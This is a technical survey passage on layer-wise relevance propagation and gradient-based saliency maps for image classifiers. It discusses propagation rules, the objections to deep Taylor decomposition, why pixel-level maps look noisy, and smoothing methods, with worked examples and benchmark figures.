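Under the basic rule, a neuron with a relevance of only 0.1 sends out two messages about fifty times that size. The ε-rule halves both and keeps their ratio the same, while the γ-rule reduces them by a factor of more than ten. But the large messages reflect a real effect, since without the second input the activation would be 5 instead of 0.1. The z⁺-rule hides this effect completely by assigning the second input zero relevance. A calmer map therefore loses information about inhibition, which raises the question of whether anything other than taste can justify the loss.

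### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offered a mathematical justification. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at some nearby point. If the expansion starts from a root point $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero, only the slope terms remain, one for each input:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} \,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

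Each first-order term in a Taylor expansion around a root point, where the function being explained is zero, can serve as the relevance of its input. This works badly for a whole network because a root point may be hard to find, or may differ from the photograph only by a faint pattern that people find meaningless, and because the gradients of a deep network are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, in terms of the layer directly below.

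The derivation in Montavon and colleagues assumes that the neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. In the example above, $c_j$ is 1. The relevance, as a function of the inputs, is then a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights. To find a point where it reaches zero, the derivation shrinks all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion and holds the others fixed.

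In the example, the first contribution has to fall from 5 to 4.9 before the neuron reaches zero. This change of 0.1 is the first input's term in the expansion, and the second input's term is zero because that input does not change. The z⁺-rule gives the same values, and the same steps produce its formula for any number of inputs. The biases must be zero or negative, because with a positive bias the neuron might never reach zero.

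Searching for a root in a different direction gives a different rule. Shrinking both inputs together ends at the origin and gives shares of 5 and −4.9, as the basic rule does. Moving in the direction of the weights gives shares proportional to the squared weights, a rule that Montavon and colleagues list for unbounded inputs. A search that stays within the limits on pixel values gives the z^B-rule.

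The propagation can continue to the next lower layer only if the new relevance is again an activation times a nearly constant factor. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is, because the factor depends on the activation only through two nested sums, which dilute the activation's effect. If every step conserves relevance and produces no negative values, the complete map also conserves relevance and has no negative values.

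### Objections to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute that the Taylor expansion supports the rules. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a constant gradient inside each linear region. A first-order expansion is therefore exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may be entirely different, and the error has no bound. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a valid root can lie, and point out that the propagation rules include no step to keep the root inside that area.

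Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a small random network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, though the theory requires all of them to. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point and the input, so the difference between the two points explained none of the score. The network was untrained and Sixt and Landgraf wanted only a counterexample, so these percentages are not estimates for VGG-16. They expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

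Their other main argument is a dilemma about how the root point depends on the input. If the root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the network's ordinary gradient times the distance from the root, plus any relevance the root itself has. The method was meant to improve on this noisy quantity. If the root moves with the input, the relevance gains an extra term for that movement, and the theory restricts the movement so little that a suitable choice can produce any map. "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient," they write. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the regions, but every layer would then add a higher order of derivative.

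Montavon and colleagues presented their constant as only approximately constant, so they never claimed that their derivation was exact. This partly answers the charge of inconsistency. But the derivation has no error bound, and an approximation without one gives little assurance about a network with a dozen or more layers. The z⁺-rule is still a well-defined way of dividing relevance, but Taylor's theorem does not justify its maps, so the case for the rule has to come from tests.

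### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the entire network. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the basic rule gives an overly intricate map in a deep network, while the αβ-rule gives a pleasing map that hardly changes with the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the αβ-rule, used in every layer, highlighted the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog".

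A composite assigns rules by position. The usual pattern has three parts:

- the ε-rule with a small ε, or simply the basic rule, in the fully connected layers
- the αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers
- the flat rule or the z^B-rule in the first layer

Negative contributions thus remain in the layers near the output, where they help distinguish classes, while the large messages that cancel each other disappear from the many convolutional layers below.

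Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this practice, which people had until then judged by looking at maps. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where one photograph often shows several labelled classes. Both datasets include boxes drawn around the objects. The localisation score was the share of positive relevance inside the box of the class in question.

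Such a score makes sense only if the networks rely on the objects. To test this, the researchers first covered either the box or everything outside it with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the logit more, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption that the object matters most, but a perfect map would not necessarily score 1.

| Rules | VOC, all objects | VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
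|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 0.535 | 0.301 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| z⁺-rule throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

"Small" means the box covers at most a quarter of the picture. The last row is a baseline for the others, since even a map with no information scores 0.547 on ImageNet, where the objects are large.

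Composites clearly outperform uniform rules on PASCAL VOC. On ImageNet, however, using the z⁺-rule throughout scores slightly higher than the composite with α = 1 over all objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' explanation is that ImageNet photographs show a single labelled class, so a map that highlights any object will usually highlight the right one. Images with several classes are a more demanding test. Using the flat rule in the first layer made almost no difference to the α = 1 composite on ImageNet.

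Sixt and Landgraf agree that composites respond to the choice of class, but question how much of the network this response reflects. In their analysis, the z⁺-rule produces a nearly fixed pattern within the convolutional layers, and the layers above can only make parts of it stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the class-specific information amounts to an 8 × 8 grid of multipliers. Composites work because convolutional networks mix little information between distant positions, so they may not work for other designs.

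### Batch normalisation and skip connections

VGG-16 and CaffeNet lack two components that a ResNet has throughout. Batch normalisation is the simpler one, since the neighbouring convolution can absorb it. If the normalisation subtracts a mean *m*, divides by a spread σ, multiplies by a learned scale *s* and adds a learned shift *t*, the convolution's new weights and bias are

$$w' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\,w \qquad\qquad b' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\,(b - m) + t$$

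The merged network computes the same scores as the original, and the ordinary propagation rules apply to it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) merge the layers this way in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, and mention the alternative of treating each normalisation as a separate small convolution. The choice can change the map, because the z⁺-rule may give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

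*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) instead passes relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. This is simpler, but it ignores the sign of the scale *s*. If *s* is negative, an input that raises the convolution's output lowers the activation after normalisation. Merging accounts for this by reversing the sign of the weight. With the pass-through, the z⁺-rule assigns relevance to inputs that lowered the activation.

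A skip connection ends in a sum of two values, and dividing relevance in proportion to them runs into the familiar problem, since the skip connection may carry 5 and the block may add −4.9. Otsuki and colleagues considered two ways of avoiding it. Symmetric splitting gives each path half. Ratio-based splitting uses the absolute values $|h_s|$ and $|h_m|$ of the skip connection and the main block:

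$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R \qquad\qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

If the relevance to be split is 0.1, the two paths in this example receive about 0.051 and 0.049. Relevance is conserved and neither share becomes very large, but the block receives positive relevance even though it nearly cancelled the signal.

The evaluation used ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Pixels were added to an empty image in order of relevance, then removed from the full image in the same order, giving two probability curves. The score is the area under the addition curve minus the area under the removal curve. Ratio-based splitting scored 0.545, symmetric splitting 0.517, and a version that sent nothing through skip connections that copy their input unchanged 0.510. Grad-CAM scored 0.371.

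Most of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from a step that Otsuki and colleagues call heat quantization, which rounds the relevance map to eight levels after the backward pass. Leaving it out of the version that scored 0.510 reduced the score to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM's. The rounding added 0.134, while the better treatment of skip connections added 0.035. Because of the rounding, the finished map no longer has to add up to the network's output score, even though the propagation itself conserves relevance exactly.

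### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, go after the division itself. Their rule has no parameters to set. For fully connected layers it multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the neuron above and divides by *n*, the number of inputs, instead of by their sum:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_i w_{ij}\,R_j$$

The neuron with contributions of +5 and −4.9 now passes on relevances of 0.25 and −0.245. Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a multiplicative factor. This is a weak guarantee, because rescaling can make any map with a nonzero total sum to the score.

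The factor also differs between neurons, so it changes the pixels' relative relevance as well as the overall scale. In the two-pixel network from the basic-rule example, the hidden neurons again have relevances of 3 and −1, but they pass on 4.5 and −0.5. The pixels end up with 0.5 and 3.5 instead of −1 and 3, so pixel 1 now counts as evidence for the class instead of against it. The rule favours strongly active neurons, and its values can't be read as shares of the score.

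Relative LRP can rank pixels usefully. Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the most relevant 15% of the input values in photographs of cats and dogs, set the rest to zero, and ran a network based on VGG-16 on the result. The network classified 81% of these pictures correctly, compared with 62% for the best competing rule. The competitors were all single rules, so the result doesn't show whether relative LRP improves on the composites commonly used in practice.

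In ResNet-50, adding the relevances from the block and the skip connection produced visible artefacts. Nyiri and Gibaru corrected this by rescaling each path to preserve its total, but this reintroduces division by a sum that could be small. The older rules performed worse in their experiments. The ε-rule overflowed unless ε was above 1, and the γ-rule gave very poor maps.

### The grid pointing game and the effect of γ

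Rao and colleagues had found that the γ-rule worked well on a deeper ResNet. They used a generalised form that allows for negative inputs, which may explain some of the disagreement. Their study also shows most directly what happens between the basic rule and the z⁺-rule.

Their test is the grid pointing game. It joins photographs of different classes into one large picture, here two rows of two, and asks for the relevance map of one of the classes. The localisation score of a grid cell *i* is its share of all positive relevance:

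$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} R_p^+}{\sum_{p} R_p^+}$$

A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25, and a map that puts all positive relevance in the right cell scores 1. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown individually. The advantage of the grid over boxes around objects is that the score does not drop when a network uses an object's surroundings, since these lie in the same cell.

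The grid test cannot settle every case, because the network processes the whole grid. If two cells show different breeds of dog, features of one may actually raise the score for the other. A map that marks both dogs loses points, even though it may correctly show what the network used.

The composite in this experiment applied the ε-rule to the fully connected layers, the z^B-rule to the first convolutional layer and the γ-rule to the remaining layers. Rao and colleagues tested γ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and in the limit of infinity, which gives the z⁺-rule. On both VGG19 and ResNet152, localisation was poor for γ up to 0.01, particularly at the pixels, and good for larger values.

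The neuron with contributions of +5 and −4.9 changes similarly. Over the same six settings, its message to the first input is 5, 4.77, 3.37, 0.92, 0.46 and 0.1. Leaving out the step to the final setting, the largest proportional drop is between γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1. Where the drop occurs depends on how closely the contributions cancel, so one neuron is not enough to predict it for a network. But the example shows why a tenfold increase in γ may matter little in one part of the range and a great deal in another.

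Rao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the preservation of relevance's sign. At the last convolutional layer, even gradient × input localises about as well as Grad-CAM. Its localisation worsens towards the pixels, where positive relevance is almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. If the layers in between pass on only positive contributions, relevance keeps its sign, and the last layer's separation between correct and incorrect cells is largely preserved at the pixels.

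On this account, a composite scores well at the pixels mainly because it already scores well at the last layer. Its map has finer detail than Grad-CAM's, but the test does not reward detail within a cell or penalise the rule for leaving out inhibition. Rao and colleagues therefore consider it an open problem to include negative contributions in the intermediate layers without losing the localisation.

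## Why pixel-level relevance looks noisy

People call a relevance map noisy for three different reasons. The first is scatter, where the relevance sits on isolated pixels across the picture. The second is instability, where the relevance changes greatly when the picture changes imperceptibly. The third is misplaced relevance, where the relevance falls on pixels that have no effect on the score. A map can have any one of these faults without the other two.

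### Scatter, instability and misplaced relevance

Suppose a score is the sum of 50 pixels scattered across the image. Gradient × input then produces a map of 50 isolated dots. The map is hard to read, but it is stable and correct. Setting any of those pixels to zero lowers the score by exactly that pixel's relevance.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate instability with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Suppose the inputs are the average brightness of the left and right halves of an evenly lit picture. At 1.01 and 1.00, gradient × input gives the left half the whole score of 1.01 and the right half nothing. If the two values swap, all the relevance moves to the right half, although the score is the same and no viewer could see the difference. The relevance is unstable even though neither map is scattered. The z⁺-rule, applied to the small ReLU network that Montavon and colleagues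 use to compute this function, gives the halves 0.51 and 0.50 before the swap and 0.50 and 0.51 after it.

The z⁺-rule is also flawed, because it can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the score. In a different network with two non-negative inputs, one hidden neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_2$. The score is the first neuron minus the second, which equals $x_1$, so the second input cannot affect it. When both inputs are 1, the z⁺-rule gives each of them 0.5, while the basic rule gives the correct 1 and 0. If the inputs are two large areas of the picture, the z⁺-rule's map is smooth and stable, but half of its relevance is in the wrong area.

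Some highlighted regions that look misplaced correctly show where the network is sensitive. On a photograph of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found that sensitivity analysis marked the empty street. They point out that drawing motorbike-like shapes on the street would raise the score, so the network is sensitive there, even though the street is not evidence for a scooter in this photograph.

### Contributions that cancel

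In the earlier example of a neuron with contributions of +5 and −4.9, the basic rule turned a small relevance into two large messages of opposite sign. In an image, the inputs that cancel are often neighbouring pixels, because many first-layer filters respond to edges by subtracting one pixel from the next.

A row of four pixels on a plain wall has the values 100, 99, 100 and 99. A filter subtracts each pixel from the one on its left, which gives 1, −1 and 1, and the ReLU sets the −1 to zero. If the score is the sum of the three neurons' outputs, it is 2. The basic rule gives the pixels relevances of +100, −99, +100 and −99. These add up to 2, as they should, but their absolute values add up to 398. On a colour scale, this bit of wall would make it hard to see an area where a few pixels contributed 5 each without any cancelling.

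The z⁺-rule gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. These values are still uneven, but they are too small to dominate the map. The αβ-rule and the γ-rule with a reasonably large γ also keep the messages in proportion to the neuron's relevance. A small ε has very little effect here. At ε = 0.01, the first pixel still gets 99.

Cancellation also makes a map unstable. Suppose a neuron subtracts 99.99 from 100, giving an activation of 0.01. If the network output's derivative with respect to this neuron is 1, the basic rule sends +100 and −99.99 to the two pixels. Darkening the first pixel by 0.02 switches the neuron off, so both messages drop to 0. Under the z⁺-rule, the same change only reduces the first pixel's message from 0.01 to 0, which is too small a difference to notice.

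### Shattered gradients

A deep network has many neurons close to switching on or off, and their effects multiply from layer to layer. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in networks with random weights. Their simplest network took one number as input and produced another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The derivative changed gradually from each input to the next when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, with neighbouring values apparently unrelated.

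The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Half of the neurons that are active for one input are therefore active for the other, so over *L* layers the inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths. The weights on the other paths are random and unrelated, so the correlation between the two derivatives is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

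Skip connections slow the decline, because a signal can pass a block without going through its ReLUs. The correlation is $(3/4)^L$ in a plain ResNet and falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.1 for a batch-normalised ResNet with 100 layers, and 0.7 if the output of each block was also scaled down to a tenth. They proved these results for fully connected networks, then saw the same contrast in convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

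This analysis supports the usual explanation for noisy relevance maps less strongly than its frequent citation suggests. It applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The formula describes typical pairs of inputs, whereas two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same neurons.

Strictly, shattering is instability in one derivative between two inputs, not scatter between pixels in one map. In a convolutional network, the two are connected. If shifting a picture by one pixel leaves the score unchanged, the gradient map shifts with the picture, and each pixel takes on the derivative its neighbour had before. So if the shift changes the derivative at each position unpredictably, neighbouring pixels in the original map must have unrelated derivatives. In real networks, the score stays only roughly the same under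 such a shift.

All of this applies to the basic rule because it equals gradient × input, and the ε-rule with a small ε is nearly the same. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left the ε-rule out of their results table because its scores were identical to the basic rule's. They attribute the basic rule's poor localisation in VGG-16 to shattering, since by their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13. On a version of the localisation score that corrects for object size, where an evenly spread map scores 1, the basic rule scored 2.13 on CaffeNet and 1.35 on VGG-16, the lowest of any method on VGG-16. The z⁺-rule scored 1.49 on CaffeNet and 1.61 on VGG-16. These results are consistent with shattering, but the two networks were also given different photographs, so depth may not be the whole reason.

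### Filters, strides and pooling

Other patterns come from particular layers. Montavon and colleagues mention noisy first-layer filters and a large stride as causes of ugly LRP maps. Stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

If the weights of a first-layer filter vary erratically, any rule that uses them, such as the z^B-rule, reproduces the erratic pattern in the relevance map. Applying the flat rule to the first layer avoids this because the flat rule ignores the weights.

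Stride affects every propagation rule. AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 filters that move four pixels at a time. Eleven is not a multiple of four, so some pixels lie under nine positions of each filter, others under six and others under four. Even if the layer above had uniform relevance and the flat rule divided it equally, some pixels would get 2.25 times as much as others, in a grid that repeats every four pixels regardless of what is in the photograph.

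Max pooling leaves a pattern of gaps when all the relevance in each four-position block goes to the largest activation, because the other three positions get none. This happens whatever rule the convolutional layers use, including the z⁺-rule, although the next convolution down blurs the gaps somewhat. Dividing the relevance within each block in proportion to the activations avoids the gaps.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect on gradients. They used a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, with detail that changes from pixel to pixel appearing as high frequencies. As they followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, its high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling step and a checkerboard pattern appeared. The same happened in a ResNet-50 with random weights. Replacing max pooling and strided convolutions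 with average pooling removed much of the pattern.

Results were similar for VGG-16, where max pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, and increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

### Removing the high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the fine detail in a gradient carries any information. They removed the high frequencies and used the rest to predict how the score would change when the picture changed slightly. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a shuffled gradient, random noise or no gradient.

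This test is easier to pass than it looks. The predicted change is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its derivative. If the change to the picture is smooth and the derivatives alternate rapidly between positive and negative, the sum is close to zero. Fine detail in the gradient can therefore affect the prediction only when the change to the picture also has fine detail.

Their other tests compare the finished maps. Faithfulness here is the score from adding and removing pixels that Otsuki and colleagues also used, so higher is better. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance of random groups of pixels and the drop in score when those pixels are removed. Stability is the distance between the maps for a picture and for a copy with random noise added, so lower is better. The figures are for ResNet-50 on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, before and after filtering:

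| Map | Faithfulness | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |

Filtering improved faithfulness but not fidelity. Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the amount of filtering to maximise faithfulness, but they did so on different images. They attribute the unchanged fidelity scores to a bias in the measure, on which random maps of scattered dots scored 0.31 and random maps with one smooth blob scored 0.14. Both kinds of random map scored close to zero on faithfulness, so smoothness alone does not raise a map's faithfulness score.

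They did not test LRP. The results for gradient × input should also apply to the basic rule, but not to the z⁺-rule or composites.

### Whether LRP is less noisy than the gradient

Early papers on LRP present it as the less noisy method. Samek and colleagues call the sensitivity map of the scooter "much noisier" than the LRP map. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) measured noise using the maps' file size and their entropy, which is higher when pixel values are less predictable, and found that LRP maps were simpler than sensitivity maps.

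The scooter map used the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which was also the main LRP setting in the 2015 comparison. The claim is believable for that rule. But the 2015 paper's explanation of the difference would cover every rule: each ReLU multiplies a gradient by zero or one, which makes it jump, while LRP passes relevance through the ReLU unchanged.

This explanation fails for the basic rule. A neuron that is switched off has no relevance to pass on, so the same jump occurs as with the neuron that subtracted 99.99 from 100. The αβ-rule avoids this jump because its messages shrink along with the neuron's relevance.

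Muzellec and colleagues found that gradient × input was steadier than the plain gradient map (0.42 against 0.67) but less steady than Grad-CAM (0.31). So the basic rule may be a little less noisy than a plain gradient in this one respect.

### Whether the noise is real

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a popular smoothing method, conjectured that maps look noisy because the gradient itself fluctuates, and called for more evidence for or against this. Later work largely supports the conjecture, but people still dispute whether the fluctuations are an artefact or correctly describe how the network computes.

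The case for an artefact rests on three premises, all from Muzellec and colleagues:

1. Networks with random weights show the same fine pattern, so it cannot be something the network learned.
2. Changing the pooling reduces the pattern, so the architecture causes it.
3. Filtering the pattern out does not make the gradient much worse at predicting the score, and makes maps more faithful.

The evidence for the first two premises is good, but neither implies that the pattern is false. A pattern that comes from the architecture and gives no information about training can still be true of the network. Max pooling is used to compute the score as well as the gradient. If a block holds activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a small change to the 3 has no effect on the score, so a gap in the map at that position is correct for small changes.

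Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They start from the premise that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They prove that, for data with strongly correlated neighbouring values, such as images, a network with sharper transitions has more high-frequency content in its gradient maps. A smoothed map therefore describes a smoother network than the real one, a mismatch they call the explanation gap. They count LRP among the methods that explain a smoother substitute for the network.

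An experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues supports the link between sharp transitions and noisy maps. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was. On four image datasets, with ten training runs each, more rounding gave cleaner gradient maps without any smoothing afterwards.

But a sharp function does not have to rely on its sharp details. Take

$$S = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

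The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, yet the derivative swings between −9 and 11. Near *x* = 1, gradient × input swings just as widely while the score stays close to 1. The derivative is correct, but it explains the score very poorly. Mehrpanah and colleagues' results show that noisy gradients describe real features of the function, but they don't show that those features decide the class.

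There is little evidence from LRP itself. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, tracked spikes of relevance in four networks as they learned to read handwritten digits. Earlier work on a network for stroke images had treated such spikes as errors and cut them off. But in the two smallest digit networks the spikes grew with training, and Tjoa and Guan concluded that they held useful information. In one of the larger networks the spikes shrank. Growth during training suggests that the spikes don't come only from the architecture, but it doesn't prove that they are useful, because a network can also learn a ripple.

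*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) presents a method that marks the regions of training images that most influenced a prediction. Its raw maps are also noisy. Bacha and George write that the noise may encode real features of the model or may come from the limits of the method. They smooth it anyway, because they consider abrupt changes in the gradient often meaningless.

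An experiment could distinguish between the two views. It would replace each of the isolated pixels with the highest relevance with the average of its neighbours and record how far the logit falls, then do the same at positions shifted by two or three pixels, which disturbs the picture about as much. The logit should fall clearly further in the first case if the network relies on the scattered pixels, and about equally in both if the scatter is an artefact. The replacements must change the pixels by a realistic amount, because for a tiny change the derivative is right by definition and both views predict the same result.

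The answer may differ between networks, so it would be good to test this on both the standard and the rounded ReLU networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues. For standard networks, the faithfulness scores of Muzellec and colleagues support the artefact view, because pixels ranked by the filtered map had more effect on the output. Their fidelity scores support neither view.

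## Smoothing the map and what it changes

If the scatter in a relevance map is mostly an artefact, smoothing it away should lose little. Researchers either average the relevance of neighbouring pixels within one map or average the maps of many altered copies of the picture. The first method measures how much each small area contributed in total to the picture's score. The second describes how the network behaves on variations of the picture, which may differ from how it behaves on the picture itself.

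In the earlier example of cancelling contributions, a row of four wall pixels had values of 100, 99, 100 and 99, and the score was 2. The basic rule gave the pixels relevances of +100, −99, +100 and −99. Averaging the four relevances gives 0.5 per pixel, or 2 for the row, which is what this bit of wall contributed to the score. Averaging over altered pictures gives quite different results.

### Shifted pictures

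Shift-averaging moves the photograph by a few pixels, computes a relevance map, moves the map back by the same amount, and repeats this for other shifts:

$$R^{\star}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}} \tau^{-1}\big(R(\tau(x))\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a shift, $\tau^{-1}$ reverses it, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of shifts. Each shift requires a forward pass and a backward pass.

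Averaging over shifted copies of the picture removes patterns that depend on how the picture lines up with the network's grid. AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time, so some pixels lie under more filter positions than others. Shifting the picture by zero to three pixels across and down gives 16 combinations. Over all 16, every pixel occupies each place in the grid once, so the unevenness averages out. Shifting also fills in the gaps from max pooling, because it changes which neurons share a pooling block. VGG-16 halves its maps five times, so its alignment repeats only every 32 pixels, and covering every case would take 1,024 shifts. A handful of shifts removes only the patterns from the lowest layers.

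Averaging does not remove noise that moves with the picture. The network applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the wall moves its +100 and −99 without changing them, and the average leaves them as they were. However, small shifts hardly alter the picture, so the average score of the shifted pictures is normally close to the original score. If the rules conserve relevance, the averaged map adds up to that average score.

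### Noisy pictures

*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient, and averages over *n* noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 copies. A map made from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The same averaging works with other maps. Bacha and George, for example, add the noise to the training image whose influence they want to map.

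The derivative of the rippled function $S = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ swings between −9 and 11. Averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.003 narrows the range to between 0.89 and 1.11.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, as the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of a different function, the score averaged over all noisy versions of the picture. For the ripple, that function is almost the same as the original, so the substitution does no harm.

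In the wall example, noise of 10% has a standard deviation of 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, while neighbouring wall pixels differ by only 1. The filters therefore respond almost entirely to the noise, and the average score is about 44 instead of 2. Multiplying the averaged derivatives by the pixel values gives roughly 51, −2, 2 and −51. The middle of the row looks calmer, but the values reflect the noisy walls and no longer add up to the clean wall's score.

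Noise can also push pixels out of the valid range, which gives the network values that were absent from its training data. A pure white pixel, for example, exceeds the maximum value in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples. It puts the probability of leaving the valid range as high as 12.6%, but this figure doesn't measure how much these samples degrade the map.

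Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the explanation gap between a smoothed map and the real network. They first compute a map's expected frequency by multiplying each spatial frequency by its strength in the map and adding up the results. The gap is the difference in expected frequency between the original map and the smoothed one. This measure is consistent and doesn't require removing pixels, but it treats any loss of fine detail as a loss of faithfulness, so removing a harmless ripple would count against a method just as much as removing detail that decides the class.

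### Blurring the finished map

A Gaussian blur leaves the picture alone and replaces each pixel's relevance with a weighted average of the relevance around it:

$$\tilde{R}_p = \sum_q G_{p-q}\,R_q$$

The weights *G* add up to 1 and fall off with distance along a bell curve. Away from the edges of the picture, the blur preserves the total relevance. It takes very little computation because it needs no further passes through the network.

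Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, proposed this blur for gradient × input and integrated gradients, and tested it on VGG11 and ResNet18. Their later study extended the work to deeper networks. They scored the maps with the grid pointing game, using photographs joined into a grid of 448 × 448 pixels. The blur kernels had a standard deviation of a quarter of their width, and the largest, at 257 pixels, was wider than a single photograph in the grid.

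On VGG19, blurring the maps made both methods localise far better, and larger kernels gave higher scores. With the largest kernel, integrated gradients at the input pixels even beat Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. This is notable because Grad-CAM explains only the layers above that one, while integrated gradients goes through the entire network.

Blurring can increase the right photograph's share of the positive relevance because it lets positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the right photograph contains a wall with relevances of +100, −99, +100 and −99, and another photograph contains a similar wall with +99, −100, +99 and −100. Counting only positive relevance, the first photograph has 200 and the second 198, so the localisation score is 0.50. After averaging within each wall, the values are +0.5 and −0.5, and the score is 1. Discarding the negative values before blurring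 removes this benefit.

Rao and colleagues saw the same separation in real maps. In one grid, unblurred gradient × input marked both a dog and a wolf, but after a blur with a 129-pixel kernel, positive relevance remained only on the dog. They explain the effect by noting that gradient × input, summed over all the pixels that affect an output, equals that output minus the biases' contribution. If each part of the score depends mainly on a fairly small area, a blur of about that size approximates the area's total contribution.

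Opposing values can still cancel in such a total. If a dog's ear contributes +50 and the collar next to it −50, a wide blur shows nothing at either place. This removes clutter when the values come from one edge filter, but it removes information when they come from two different objects.

The blurred maps also came to resemble Grad-CAM in how well they did on individual pictures. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of each blurred map at the input:

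| Kernel width in pixels | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient × input, VGG19 | Gradient × input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

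The rise from 0.30 to 0.78 means the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures. These values do not measure whether the methods highlight the same pixels, although the examples in the study look alike.

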